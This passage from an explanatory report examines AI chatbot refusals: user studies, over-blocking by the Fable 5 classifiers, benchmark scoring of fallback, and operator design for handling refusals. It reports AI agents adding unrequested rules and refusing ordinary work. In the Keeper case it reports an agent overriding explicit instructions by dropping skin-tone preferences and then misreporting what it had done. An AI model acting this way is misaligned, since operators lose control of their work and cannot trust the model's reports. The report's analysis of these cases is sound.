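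A model's style of refusing is fairly consistent. When Li and colleagues collected a second set of responses from 13 of the models, the rates of the features were almost the same (a correlation of 0.98). An operator can therefore learn from a modest sample what a model's refusals typically sound like, though predicting when one will occur is much harder. But the study covered only the models' text, and its prompts were harmful single requests. A refusal on the twentieth turn of a harmless project may be worded differently, and people may read the same words differently in that context.

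### When a chatbot withdraws support

The research that comes closest to studying abrupt refusals is about people who use chatbots for emotional support. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals in the United States, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Of the 32 users, 13 had been refused by a chatbot.

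In the survey, people read accounts of refusals drawn from news reports and online discussions and rated their psychological effect from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Users gave an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07, both close to the middle. Individual ratings varied so much that the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. Together, the two groups rated the long-term effects (4.07) as better than the short-term ones (3.49). These ratings are guesses, since nobody followed the people in the accounts.

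The interviews are more informative because people described what happened before and after the refusal. Tang and colleagues divide the experience into five stages:

- the expectations a person brings
- the moment something sets off the refusal
- its wording
- any referral to other help
- what the person does afterwards

One man had read newspaper articles about people talking to chatbot characters and heard from acquaintances about their wonderful conversations with ChatGPT. He came to think of it as something like a friend. A woman who manages a disability used chatbots to save her energy for the people in her life. She started with administrative tasks and moved on to very personal conversations after a parent died. Both expected the chatbot to keep helping because it had helped before.

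Sometimes the refusal seemed to come from a misunderstanding. Another man mentioned that one drink now made him tired, whereas a couple had not when he was young. He was talking about getting older, but the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. After that, he no longer felt it was on his side, and he began to wonder what would happen to the things he had told it. A woman discussing prayer got a message saying that the chatbot couldn't break curses, which she had not asked it to do.

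Users described these refusals as the loss of a relationship. The man who thought of ChatGPT as a friend was angry and sad when it stopped discussing a subject, and said "I felt like I was losing a friend." Another user felt "kind of betrayed" when a chatbot wouldn't help during an argument online, despite knowing it was a machine with safety rules.

A gentler refusal didn't always help. The woman with a disability found flat refusals shaming, but had come to prefer them to replies that quietly changed direction, because she could tell what had happened. She said the indirect replies could feel gentler to people who were new to chatbots, but for regular users they were "camouflage" that made it harder to tell what was going on. Her experience is a reason to doubt that the partial compliance in Zheng and colleagues' experiment would keep its advantage over months of use. Their participants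 saw it once, while she had seen its equivalent often enough to recognise the stock phrases.

Many refusals ended by recommending professional help. Some users found this useful later, particularly the man who thought of ChatGPT as a friend and lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. Others already knew that professional help existed, or feared that calling a crisis line would bring the police. The professionals understood that being given only a crisis number could feel like being hung up on, but they generally supported referrals because they thought it too risky to rely on a chatbot's answer in a crisis.

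After being refused, one user moved to Gemini, and others came to accept that the refusal was a safety measure. The professionals thought the chatbots lacked a way to repair the relationship. When a therapist has to act on a client's suicidal plans, the client may feel betrayed, but the therapist can work on rebuilding trust at the next session. A chatbot that only repeats itself can't do this. According to *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), users escalate or stop interacting when a chatbot repeats a refusal word for word over several turns.

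These interviews show that a refusal after a long period of support can hurt, and they suggest why, but they can't show how common this is. The six participants volunteered, perhaps because the experience had stayed with them. The study also has no comparison group of people refused in their first message, and someone in distress might feel nearly as bad about a refusal at the start. People who use a chatbot to write invoices may feel little of this, however long they have used it.

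### What the ratings leave out

None of these studies compares the same refusal after different amounts of cooperation. Nahar and colleagues varied the number of refusals and placed them at random. Zheng and colleagues came slightly closer, probably unintentionally. They put each chatbot's two questions in random order, so about half of the refusals came after the same chatbot had fully answered a question. But their main results don't separate the two orders, and one answer on another topic is very little cooperation.

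An advantage of prepared exchanges is that everyone in a group sees the same words. If one group is less satisfied, the researchers can be fairly sure that the difference in wording or frequency is the cause. A live chatbot would give each person different replies, making the causes harder to separate.

Participants have little at stake in a prepared exchange. The people in Nahar and colleagues' study earned $2.94 regardless of how good the answers were. They hadn't chosen the questions and had no use for the answers. Someone who has spent an evening writing a eulogy with a chatbot would have more at stake if it declined to write the passage about how his brother died. The funeral might be the next morning, with only half the speech written. A satisfaction score would show that he was unhappy, but not that he had spent an hour rephrasing the request and then left the passage out.

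Participants also couldn't do what people normally do after a refusal, such as ask again, explain themselves, open another chatbot or give up. Much of the harm from a refusal depends on these actions. An annoying refusal that someone can resolve by adding a sentence does less harm than a polite one he can't get past.

None of the studies covers operators. The professionals in Tang and colleagues' study have responsibilities to clients, but they don't run the chatbots. Operators face different losses, such as staff time, refunds, unfinished jobs and customers who leave without complaining. If an agent stops halfway through a batch of invoices, the operator may also have no conversation to rate. The evidence on operators comes mainly from complaints and company statements, which can describe such losses but can't show how often they happen.

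### The missing experiment on timing

A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no experiment that varies when a refusal comes in a conversation. Older work might contain one, but Nahar and colleagues still listed the timing of refusals as a question for future research in September 2026.

It isn't clear whether a refusal hurts more late in a conversation than early on. A late refusal might hurt more because the person has put in more work and has come to expect help, as Zheng and colleagues' finding about expectations and the interviews suggest. But it might hurt less, since Nahar and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people who have had successful interactions with a system are more tolerant of its later errors. One refusal after nineteen good answers might seem like a minor lapse, whereas a refusal on the second turn might convince someone that the chatbot is useless.

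An experiment could test this with a task that people care about a little. Each participant would spend an hour with a live chatbot writing a leaflet for a ghost walk with twelve stops. They would invent the ghosts themselves, but everyone would be asked to include a grocer who poisoned his lodger. Half of the participants would make the grocer the second stop and half the eleventh, and the chatbot would refuse to write that stop in the same words each time. It would help with everything else, and everyone could carry on to the end.

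This comparison alone wouldn't show why a late refusal was worse, because participants might be tired by the eleventh stop. Two more groups could ask the chatbot twelve unrelated questions, with the one about the poisoner again coming second or eleventh. If timing mattered only for the leaflet, the cause would probably be the unfinished work. If it mattered equally for the unrelated questions, tiredness or the run of earlier answers would better explain it. Further groups could see an error message instead of a refusal at the same point, to separate the effect of being refused from the effect of being interrupted.

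Satisfaction ratings would barely show whether a late refusal was worse than an early one, because bare refusals already score about 1.2 out of 5. The researchers would do better to record how long participants took to finish, how often they rephrased the request, whether they gave up, and whether they chose the same chatbot for a second paid task. Participants should also answer some questions the next day, because at the end of the hour they would remember a refusal at the eleventh stop more freshly than one at the second.

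The experiment would be affordable. The researchers would need about 175 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between an early and a late group. To have the same chance of detecting that the effect of timing is 0.3 standard deviations larger for the leaflet than for unrelated questions, they would need about 350 people in each of the four groups, or 1,400 in all. Paying all 1,400 for an hour at the rate Nahar and colleagues paid would cost about $15,000 before fees.

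A version for operators would need a different task and fewer, more specialised participants. Developers could each supervise an agent that reconciles a small company's accounts. The agent would stop after five records for some developers and after 300 for others. The researchers would time how long each developer took to notice the stop, identify which part of the system caused it, and correct the accounts. They could also count the records each developer entered twice or missed. Some developers could get a log of completed steps and others only the refusal, which would show how much of the delay and error comes from the refusal itself and how much from not knowing where the work stopped.

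## What developers and customers have reported

The evidence about operators comes from bug reports, forum posts, news stories, outside tests of the models, and statements by the AI companies.

Complaints are poor evidence of how often something goes wrong, even though each one is good evidence that it went wrong for one person. Suppose 20 million people use a chatbot and its safeguards wrongly interrupt 1% of them. If one in a thousand of those 200,000 people posts a complaint, there will be 200 posts. But there would also be 200 posts if the safeguards wrongly interrupted 10% of users and only one in ten thousand of them posted, so someone who read every post couldn't tell which had happened.

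Some problems may also go unreported, because people don't complain about a switch they haven't noticed. A commenter on the forum post *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* was moved from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. Opus 4.8's work was good enough that the commenter would not have known about the switch without the notice. And some critics may have something to promote. One post from July 2026, quoted in NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026), called Fable 5 "totally nerfed" and sent readers to another AI service.

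The companies can count every conversation, but they also decide what to count, and nobody outside checks the result. Anthropic's launch figure for Fable 5, less than 5% of sessions, doesn't separate mistakes from intended blocks. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) reports that the company didn't immediately reply when asked to quantify the refusals.

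Outside tests partly avoid both problems, because the tester knows how many tasks there were and can calculate a refusal rate, and the developer doesn't do the counting. But the tester picks the tasks, and a company that answers questions about lost parcels learns very little from a high refusal rate on difficult science questions.

### The launch of Fable 5

Within a day or so of Fable 5's launch on 9 June 2026, users had filed many bug reports about Anthropic's Claude Code on GitHub. Mike Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Claude Code was switching him to Opus 4.8 on the first turn of nearly every session. In one of those sessions, he had typed only "hello!".

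Famulare reported that the context held no project files and that the model had made no tool calls. The greeting probably did not cause the switch. Since the switch happened in almost every session on his account, the trigger was more likely something that came with each session, such as the tool's own instructions, a stored setting or Anthropic's assessment of the account. An epidemic modeler might well have a stored note that mentions a disease. This explanation is a guess, and Famulare could not check most of it.

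Other reports from the first days involved equally ordinary work. According to Claburn, one user couldn't get help editing a CV for a job as an application security architect, and another asked Anthropic to allow Fable 5 for laboratory management systems that did no research. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist, complained that the word "cancer" alone triggered the biology safeguard. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Silent Sabotage Mode*, a paying customer reports setting off a safeguard by asking it to convert a Markdown file (plain text with simple formatting marks) to a PDF.

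Journalists who tried the model had similar trouble. Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that it fell back to Opus 4.8 when tested with basic questions about cancer. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes a downgrade after the writer asked "What is protein?" on the Wednesday after the launch. By the time the article came out, the same question got a normal answer. Anthropic may have adjusted the classifier, or the context may have differed.

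A spokesperson told Business Insider that Anthropic had chosen to be "overly conservative" about biology, so the blocks on cancer and protein weren't false positives. The blocks on the CV, the PDF and "hello!" are harder to defend, because even a very broad rule about biology and hacking shouldn't cover them.

In a statement to The Register on 10 June, an Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged that the safeguards were too strict and said the company was working to reduce false positives in biological research. Silicon Canals reported that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called them "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Anthropic was also introducing a programme to give approved biologists access to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. The programme might suit an institute that studies epidemics, but it would not help people doing unrelated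 work, such as editing a CV.

### What refusals did to test scores

Professional testers ran into the same safeguards. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, describes how several of them coped.

In Agents' Last Exam, a test of how well agents carry out long tasks with checkable results, evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. Some tasks were switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer, so the evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

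A tester then has to decide how to score diverted tasks. Suppose Model A answers 70 of a test's 100 tasks and gets 56 right. Its safeguards pass the other 30 to an older model, which gets 15 right. A rival without such safeguards attempts all 100 tasks. It gets 47 of the 70 that Model A answered right, and 18 of the other 30.

| How the tester treats the 30 diverted tasks | Model A | Rival |
|---|---|---|
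| Counts the older model's answers | 71% | 65% |
| Counts them as failures | 56% | 65% |
| Leaves them out for both models | 80% | 67% |

Model A wins by six points in a product that uses fallback (top row), loses by nine in a product that doesn't (middle row), and wins by thirteen on work that its safeguards don't affect (bottom row). All three scores are correct and come from the same answers.

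Vals AI, a company that tests models on economically useful work, published two sets of results for Fable 5, one using Opus 4.8's answers to the questions that the safeguards stopped and one counting those refusals as failures. The score on its overall index barely changed, from 75.14% with Opus 4.8's answers to 74.92% without them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th. That gap can only come from stopped questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so the safeguards must have stopped at least 37% of the test.

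Artificial Analysis, another testing company, counted the fallback answers. Opus 4.8 had handled roughly 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly science questions, and the blended score of 64.9 put Fable 5 in first place, 3.5% above Opus 4.8 itself. That lead is small enough for the scoring rule to matter. If Opus 4.8 got half of the diverted tasks right, counting them as failures would have cost Fable 5 around four points and put it below the older model. (This is a rough figure, because the index combines ten tests.)

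On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, close to the 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On diverted tasks the rate was 17.6%. Over the whole test, Fable 5 scored 22.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 24.0%. Fable 5's overall score implies that only about 15% of the tasks were diverted, which doesn't quite fit the reported refusal rate of 35%. The evaluators may have counted refusals and diverted tasks differently.

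An operator who reads only the top line of a ranking could easily choose the wrong model. A firm that summarises toxicology reports through the API, with no fallback set up, would have got performance much closer to 94th place than to second, while a firm that schedules plumbers would probably have noticed no difference.

### Complaints after the July relaunch

Soon after Fable 5 came back on 1 July, developers reported that its new cybersecurity classifier interrupted harmless coding, as Anthropic had warned it would. According to *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5*, the model would not scan source code for unused lines without first switching to Opus. People who wrote in C, C++ and Rust, which are often used for software that works closely with hardware, seemed to have the most trouble.

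Users suspected particular words, including "security", "vulnerable", "unsafe" and "hook". In Rust, `unsafe` marks code that the usual automatic checks don't cover. A hook is a place where one piece of software attaches to another. Rust programmers can't avoid such words by rewording their requests. But the words may not be the trigger, because low-level code also resembles attack code in other ways. Renaming a hook and resending the otherwise unchanged file several times would help show whether the word mattered, but users didn't report any such tests in their complaints.

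Biology questions also continued to be blocked, because the biology classifier was still the broad one. Users posted screenshots of blocked questions about how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly and about the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research. Someone who asked about mitochondria got a basic answer, with a notice that the safeguards were "intentionally broad right now". Several users pointed out that schools teach this material, and some threatened to cancel.

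IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that BridgeMind, a group that tests models on coding, found much lower scores when it reran its tests after the relaunch. The debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9, and the refactoring score (tidying code without changing what it does) fell from 73.6 to 38.4. BridgeMind blamed fallbacks to Opus 4.8. Nobody has independently verified the results.

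The explanation also looks incomplete. Opus 4.8 was only slightly behind Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's index, so replacing one with the other shouldn't lower the score by 60 points. The drop would make more sense if many of the tasks ended with no answer and BridgeMind scored those as failures. AInauten's news digest *Fable 5 kehrt mit strengeren Filtern und Opus-Fallback zurück* mentions another test, Apex Sway, on which Fable 5 scored about 10 points lower than in June. Both tests suggest that coding with Fable 5 got worse in July, but they don't help estimate by how much.

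### Codex users flagged for ordinary work

OpenAI's customers have made similar complaints about Codex. In February 2026, soon after the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's system mistakenly flagged some users for cyber abuse. One participant in an online discussion at the time blamed a bug, which OpenAI seemed to have fixed, and said most affected users could keep using the model without doing anything. Another participant objected to paying for one model and having a worse one handle the task.

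A bug of this kind can flag someone whose work has nothing to do with security. That makes it harder to anticipate than an overly broad classifier, which responds to something in the work, so that a developer can learn to expect trouble with, say, password code. If both produce the same message, the developer may spend a day rewriting harmless prompts when the fault is in someone else's software.

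The developer whose export tool led to an unexplained warning wrote to support again without success. According to a later reply in *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, apparently his, support staff treated the first appeal as final and answered every further message by referring to it. His business software also needs logins, backups, data migrations and administrative pages, and he couldn't tell which of these were safe to work on with Codex.

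He had also found several threads by other developers who believed that OpenAI had wrongly flagged them, but he said he couldn't judge their cases. No one else outside OpenAI can either, because the posts describe the developers' work but don't include the conversations.

### The sabotage dispute of November 2026

In late November, developers began to accuse Claude of accepting their work and then quietly spoiling it, a more serious complaint than refusal. Pietro Schirano, an AI developer, started the row on 24 November with a post saying that Claude models tried to sabotage research "at every stage". According to MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026), the post had nearly 3 million views within days. Schirano also built an add-on called "DoNotSabotage", which passes Claude's work to a model from OpenAI or Google.

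A developer of pixel art models who posts as Astropulse compared a model he had built with Claude to one built with Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The first was still producing broken images after 24,000 training steps, while the second was producing clean ones after 4,000. He said that Claude had ignored explicit instructions, slowed the training and given the model too few high-resolution examples, and that all the tests had passed anyway.

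Edwin Arbus, who works in communications at Anthropic, replied that the comparison wasn't side by side, because the Neon session "was started on top of Claude". This is a serious objection, because someone who builds a thing a second time, with the failed first version at hand, usually does better. A fair comparison would start both models from the same files with the same instructions, several times each. But that advantage doesn't explain why the first version was so poor. Arbus asked for the session numbers, and Astropulse said he was putting the material together.

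#### The dating service

The most detailed evidence came from Jake Kozloski, the head of Keeper, a dating service that uses AI to match its members. His engineer compiled a timeline from Claude's logs, the company's messages and the code history. The fullest account of this evidence is an article from the blog ZeroHedge, reposted by Freedom Bunker (2026).

Keeper was building a model to predict which people its members find attractive. On 15 October an engineer told Claude to test every preference about looks, including skin tone. On 20 October the head of machine learning said to keep all of them unless they made the predictions worse, and Claude agreed. An hour later a helper agent working under Claude labelled ethnicity a "protected trait" and set it aside. Half an hour after that, another helper set aside skin tone too.

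Two days later Claude told the engineer that members' preferences about skin tone would stay. Its review agent then said that a human should decide. The agent fixing the code removed the preferences anyway, and Claude reported that it had fixed "two real problems". On 19 November Claude drafted a message telling the head of machine learning that every preference was included.

Keeper says that about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences completely. Nearly a quarter of that 6.5% had also asked for something unrelated to skin tone, which they lost because the code threw out the whole entry if any part of it mentioned skin tone. Someone who asked for light skin and blue eyes, for example, lost both preferences.

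The logs are much better evidence than a general impression that Claude has been unhelpful, but they don't show a plan to deceive. The writer Crémieux, one of two people Kozloski invited to check them, objected to the word "silently". On 22 October Claude had told the engineer that "the fix drops those preferences", and one line in the summary sent for review also mentioned this. Kozloski answered that nobody had asked for the rule, and that no human read every line at a company producing about a million lines of code a week. Both points seem right. Claude broke its instructions and gave contradictory accounts of what it had done, and nobody at Keeper was reading closely enough to notice.

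The code also threw out preferences that mentioned features the model didn't track, such as freckles. Freckles are not a protected trait, so at least part of the damage looks like bad programming rather than ideology.

#### Asking another model, and asking Claude

Several of the accusers had asked Neon to look for sabotage. Kozloski says he told it to check whether Claude had sabotaged the code. Another developer, Wappy, asked it to find where Claude had put "unnecessary guardrails, arbitrary blocks, and nonsense". Neon classified 142 of 413 code changes as "security theater".

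A question like this largely determines the kind of answer it gets. Any large program contains odd limits, slow functions and leftover rules, and a model told to find guardrails will label them as guardrails. Neon's findings can still be useful as a list of places to look. One finding for Wappy was that graphics chips sat idle 74% to 84% of the time while Claude's agents checked for messages, which a person can measure. To find out whether Claude's code is unusually bad, Wappy could give Neon a mix of code by Claude, other models and people, with the names removed, and ask for faults of every kind.

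Other users put the question to Claude. One who pressed it about Keeper was told "That was sabotage of that user, full stop", although Claude added that it could not confirm or rule out a motive. Drew Breunig, who runs a software company, thinks that such replies prove nothing. He makes the point about apologies in general in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026). According to RBC-Ukraine, relaying a TechCrunch report, his reason is that a model questioned after a session that went badly nearly always apologises, even if its decision was right.

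If the context contains an angry customer, a list of failures and the word "sabotage", a chat model is likely to write a confession. It may have no record of why an earlier session chose one line of code over another. A customer could probably get an apology for a correct decision by complaining about it in the same tone. The apology would be better evidence of a fault if Claude confessed only when something had gone wrong, but nobody in the dispute showed that it does.

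#### Anthropic's explanation

Arbus wrote that Claude "has not been trained to sabotage work". He blamed what Anthropic calls overcaution, in which Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it made up during a long task. He said this also happens outside machine learning and in Anthropic's own work. He also said the company does not degrade answers about AI research while serving them. The exception was the first two days of Fable 5, when the hidden safeguard was in place.

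Overcaution fits the Keeper timeline fairly well. One agent writes "protected trait" in a note, and the next agent reads the note in its context and treats it as a requirement. By 20 November, an agent working on a different task had picked up the rule that skin tone was protected. This could happen without anyone training Claude to harm a dating service. But the explanation comes from the accused company, and it doesn't obviously explain Astropulse's slow training or Wappy's idle chips.

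Some of the poor machine-learning work may have other causes. Anthropic openly limited what Fable 5.2 learned about certain kinds of AI research. In the launch post that Breunig quotes, the company says Fable 5.2 performs at about the level of Opus 5.5 in areas such as improving the design of language models. This limit applies to every customer and doesn't depend on detecting a competitor. *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) also reports, citing Anthropic's system card, that the related Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. An operator could be left with much the same unfinished project whether a model gave up early or spoiled the work on purpose.

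The original system card for Fable 5 added to the confusion. It described the hidden safeguard and was still on Anthropic's site in November, with no note that the policy had changed. People posted screenshots of it as proof of Claude's current behavior, but by then Anthropic's API documentation listed "frontier_llm" among the reasons for a visible refusal, with a warning that harmless machine-learning work can trigger it.

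#### Changing the work and refusing it

Someone replied to Astropulse, "I feel like this is worse than saying no." That is probably true for many operators. If Claude had refused on 20 October to include skin tone, Keeper's engineer would have known within a minute what was missing. He could have argued, written that part himself or used another model. Instead he got code that ran and passed its tests, and the company didn't find the gap until more than a month later, when other work already depended on the code.

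A refusal also leaves the decision with the operator. Claude could have declined to write the code and explained that a matching service shouldn't filter people by skin tone. Plenty of people would think so, and Keeper might have agreed after a discussion, but the decision was the company's to make, within the law. By agreeing and then doing something else, Claude denied Keeper that choice, whether or not the rule was a good one.

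A commenter in rarisma's discussion thread *Anthropic apologizes for invisible Claude Fable guardrails* (2026) made the same demand about the hidden safeguards: "Fail cleanly. Anything else makes it too difficult to rely on." But an abrupt refusal isn't always a clean failure. An agent that stops after changing half the files in a project can leave it in a worse state than one that finishes but adds a small unwanted rule. A casual user may prefer a story with one scene toned down to no story. The case against silent changes is strongest when other people rely on the result and nobody reads all of it, as with much of operators' work.

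### What the incidents cost

Reported losses range from a few minutes' work on a CV to a substantial sum of money. Youssof Al Toukhi, who runs a mobile game studio, says that code from Claude broke the advertising tracking for 60% of the players testing his game and cost him "tens of thousands". He says Claude had treated a four-day-old draft consultation paper as law. His audit found 58 such policies in the game and traced about 40 to AI agents. The rest came from his own team or unfinished settings.

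Finding the cause takes time even when the damage is small. Famulare had to cut a session down to one word before he could show that his files weren't the cause. The customer whose PDF request set off a safeguard had a poor day overall with Fable 5 and wondered whether a hidden limit was the reason. "I'll never know", the customer wrote. It may have been an ordinary bad day, but an operator in that position can't tell whether to rewrite the instructions, report a fault or wait.

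Refusals also make it harder to choose a model. ARC Prize, which runs a well-known set of reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for 30 days, so the company would have held copies of the private puzzles. Other testers published scores in June, but those soon went out of date.

Trust seems to take the longest to recover. Astropulse said he would stop using Anthropic's models until the matter was "provably resolved". The customer with the PDF also planned to cancel, and was glad to have a coding setup that could switch between companies. That customer had little confidence that OpenAI would behave better. Five months after Anthropic dropped Fable 5's hidden limits, people still cited them as a reason to distrust the company.

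That history makes a denial hard to accept, even if it is true. Guillaume Verdon, a technology entrepreneur, asked Anthropic for outside tests showing that Claude doesn't sabotage machine-learning research. Monitor.hr's *Umjetna inteligencija razvila prirodnu pakost*, a Croatian press summary, claims that independent measurements already show Claude doing worse when it recognises work on a rival system, but doesn't identify the measurements. Anthropic could use the session numbers Arbus requested to investigate Astropulse's case, but everyone else would still have to rely on the company's account of what it found.

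## Building a product that copes with a sudden refusal

Operators can't prevent every refusal, but they can decide in advance how their product will respond. Anthropic and OpenAI both document signals that a program can use to detect when a safeguard has stopped a request. Operators have to read those signals correctly, protect the work already done, and set up a second model before anyone needs it.

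Suppose a company sells zoos an agent that reads veterinary records, orders medicines and writes a monthly report. Most of this is routine, but when the agent handles records for the reptile house, it reads about snake venom and its effects on the body, which a biology classifier may flag.

### Find the cause

Anthropic describes three ways its API can turn down a request. If a classifier intervenes, the API returns a successful response (HTTP status 200) with the stop reason "refusal". If the input fails a validation or copyright check, the API returns an error with a status code in the 400s. If the model declines in its own words, the response is ordinary text with nothing in its structure to mark it as a refusal.

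A monitoring system that only counts errors will therefore miss every classifier refusal. In the zoo product, the first sign might be a blank report that a keeper opens on Monday morning. Error counts also miss refusals in batches, which are large sets of requests that the API processes in the background, because a refused item is marked "succeeded". In Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for running agents, a refused turn leaves the session idle and can have the same stop reason as a turn that ended normally, so the program also has to check the separate stop details.

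A classifier refusal often comes with a category. Anthropic lists five: cybersecurity, biology, work on competing AI models, extraction of the model's reasoning, and other general harms. The category can be empty, so the program should check the stop reason first and use the category only to decide what to do next. Anthropic may change the wording of the accompanying explanation, so the product can show it to people but shouldn't search it for particular phrases.

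Anthropic's guidance has been inconsistent about refusals written by the model. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide from the model's launch, says that these also carry the "refusal" stop reason. The later documentation says they arrive as standard text. The safe course is to check both the stop reason and the text of a sample of answers. Another model can do most of that reading, though it will make labelling mistakes like those in Larsen's study.

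OpenAI's API uses a wider mix of signals. The developer reference page *Get a model response* lists most of them, and OpenAI's cybersecurity guide describes another, the `cyber_policy` error.

| What happened | Anthropic's API | OpenAI's API |
|---|---|---|
| The model declined | Ordinary text | Part of the message has the type "refusal" |
| A filter left the answer unfinished | Successful response, stop reason "refusal" | Response marked incomplete, reason "content_filter" |
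| A biology safeguard blocked the request | As above, category "bio" | Error `bio_policy` |
| A cybersecurity safeguard blocked the request | As above, category "cyber" | Error `cyber_policy` |
| The operator sent too many requests | Rate-limit error | Error `rate_limit_exceeded` |

An OpenAI model can decline in the middle of an ordinary paragraph, so an operator shouldn't assume that every refusal will carry the "refusal" label.

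The `cyber_policy` error can mean either that OpenAI has blocked one request or that it has temporarily withdrawn access to the model. Other requests usually show which it is. If a question about a parrot's diet fails with the same error a minute after a request involving venom records, the problem is probably access to the model rather than the venom records.

### Discard the fragment and save the work

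Anthropic tells developers to treat an answer cut off by a classifier as incomplete and discard it. A fragment that looks finished can be dangerous. "Give the cobra a second dose" is a complete sentence, but the model may have been about to add "only if the swelling returns". Cut-off answers also cause problems for agents, which use tools by writing structured instructions. Bricken and colleagues warn that a program can't read an instruction that breaks off halfway.

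The exception is a fallback that continues from the unfinished text. On the next turn, the operator should send back that text and the marker showing where the second model took over, but drop the first model's unfinished tool instructions and private reasoning. The marker has to stay in its original position, because the API may reject the next request if the program moves or deletes it. That error looks like a new fault, although it comes from the previous turn.

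Discarding text doesn't undo an agent's earlier actions, and OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* says that stopping a request doesn't reverse them either. OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised agent behaviour runs alongside the agent, so an action may already be complete when the monitor stops the conversation.

The operator therefore needs checkpoints, which are records of progress kept outside the conversation. Suppose the zoo's agent is about to order antivenom. The program first saves a reference number and a note that it intends to place the order, then places the order under that number and saves the supplier's confirmation. If a refusal comes between the two records, the program will find the note without a confirmation on its next run and can check with the supplier whether the order exists. Without the first record, the agent would probably order again, and the operator would discover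 the mistake only on delivery.

A checkpoint should also record the remaining work, because the second model may not have the first one's private reasoning, and a person who takes over has neither model's. A note such as "Finished lizards, cobra order confirmed, python records unread" would be enough for the second model or the person to continue.

When OpenAI's monitor stops an agent, the program gets the error `misalignment_policy_violation`. OpenAI tells operators to send no further actions for that conversation and not to retry automatically. It also tells them to keep the request IDs and tool records, then have the person responsible compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do. The API has no general way to resume such a conversation.

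Some requests to OpenAI's API produce only an alert, depending on how the product preserves the conversation between calls. The agent then continues unless the operator's own program stops it. Even when an alert reports a pause, the agent may still be running, so the operator has to check the state of the task.

### Stop, ask or fall back

Falling back to a second model is the best choice for most routine work, provided the operator has tried that model on the same tasks. Stopping is better when a weaker answer could do more harm than a late one. For example, the zoo company might let another model finish the monthly report but not calculate a dose. Asking the user makes sense when the user knows something that would change the answer or cares which model writes it.

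When a request is blocked for trying to extract the model's reasoning, there is no recommended fallback, so the operator has to find and change the instruction that caused the block. That instruction can be hidden in a tool description or a form field called "reasoning". Anthropic suggests asking for a short explanation of the answer instead, or reading the summary of the model's reasoning that the API can supply separately.

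#### Server-side fallback

With server-side fallback, the operator adds a setting to the request, and Anthropic's system retries a blocked request on another model. The value "default" lets Anthropic choose the model according to the category. The operator can instead name up to three models, which the system tries in order. This suits a company that has tested a particular substitute and doesn't want Anthropic to change it.

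Only a classifier refusal triggers this kind of fallback. If the first model is overloaded or the operator has exceeded its rate limit (the amount of traffic Anthropic allows in a given period), the API returns an error, which the program must handle separately.

To keep a conversation on the substitute model for about an hour, Anthropic stores a hash of the conversation (a short code calculated from its text), not the text itself. This routing isn't guaranteed, so the first model may answer again at any time.

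The substitute model has its own rate limit. If it has no capacity left, the API returns the original refusal and usually names a model that the program can try directly. The customer then sees a refusal even though the substitute might have answered.

Operators can easily underestimate how much capacity the substitute needs. Suppose 50 conversations switch to it in an hour and each continues for another 12 turns. The substitute has to answer the 50 blocked requests and up to 600 later ones. If the company had bought only enough capacity for the 50 blocked requests, most of the reptile keepers would lose service, while the bird keepers would notice nothing.

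#### Client-side fallback

With client-side fallback, the operator's program sends the second request. Anthropic supplies code for this in its software libraries, and it works on cloud platforms where the server-side version isn't available. The program has to record which model accepted the conversation. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, supports only client-side fallback. Batches don't support the server-side version either, so the operator has to collect the refused items and resubmit them to another model.

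The operator has to apply the chosen method to every request, because Anthropic provides no account-wide switch. Bricken and colleagues point out that retry buttons often build their own requests and leave the setting out. The product then works until a customer presses "Try again" and gets a bare refusal. Subagents, helper agents that work on part of a task, need the setting too. If one of them falls back, the others stay on the original model, so a single report can contain work by both models.

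#### When the whole account loses access

Switching to another model from the same AI provider may not help if the provider has restricted the operator. OpenAI's API lets an operator attach a safety identifier, a stable code for each end user, to every request. The tutoring company with 5,000 students could create each student's code from an internal account number, so that it reveals no name. In cybersecurity cases, OpenAI may then limit only the student concerned, after warnings and human review. An operator that thinks OpenAI has wrongly limited its access can ask support to restore it before the usual seven days are up.

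When OpenAI is highly confident of a violation, it may completely block the identifier involved, and it currently can't reverse the block. An operator who gave a whole classroom the same identifier would lose the main benefit, which is that a block affects only one person.

### Asking what the user is trying to do

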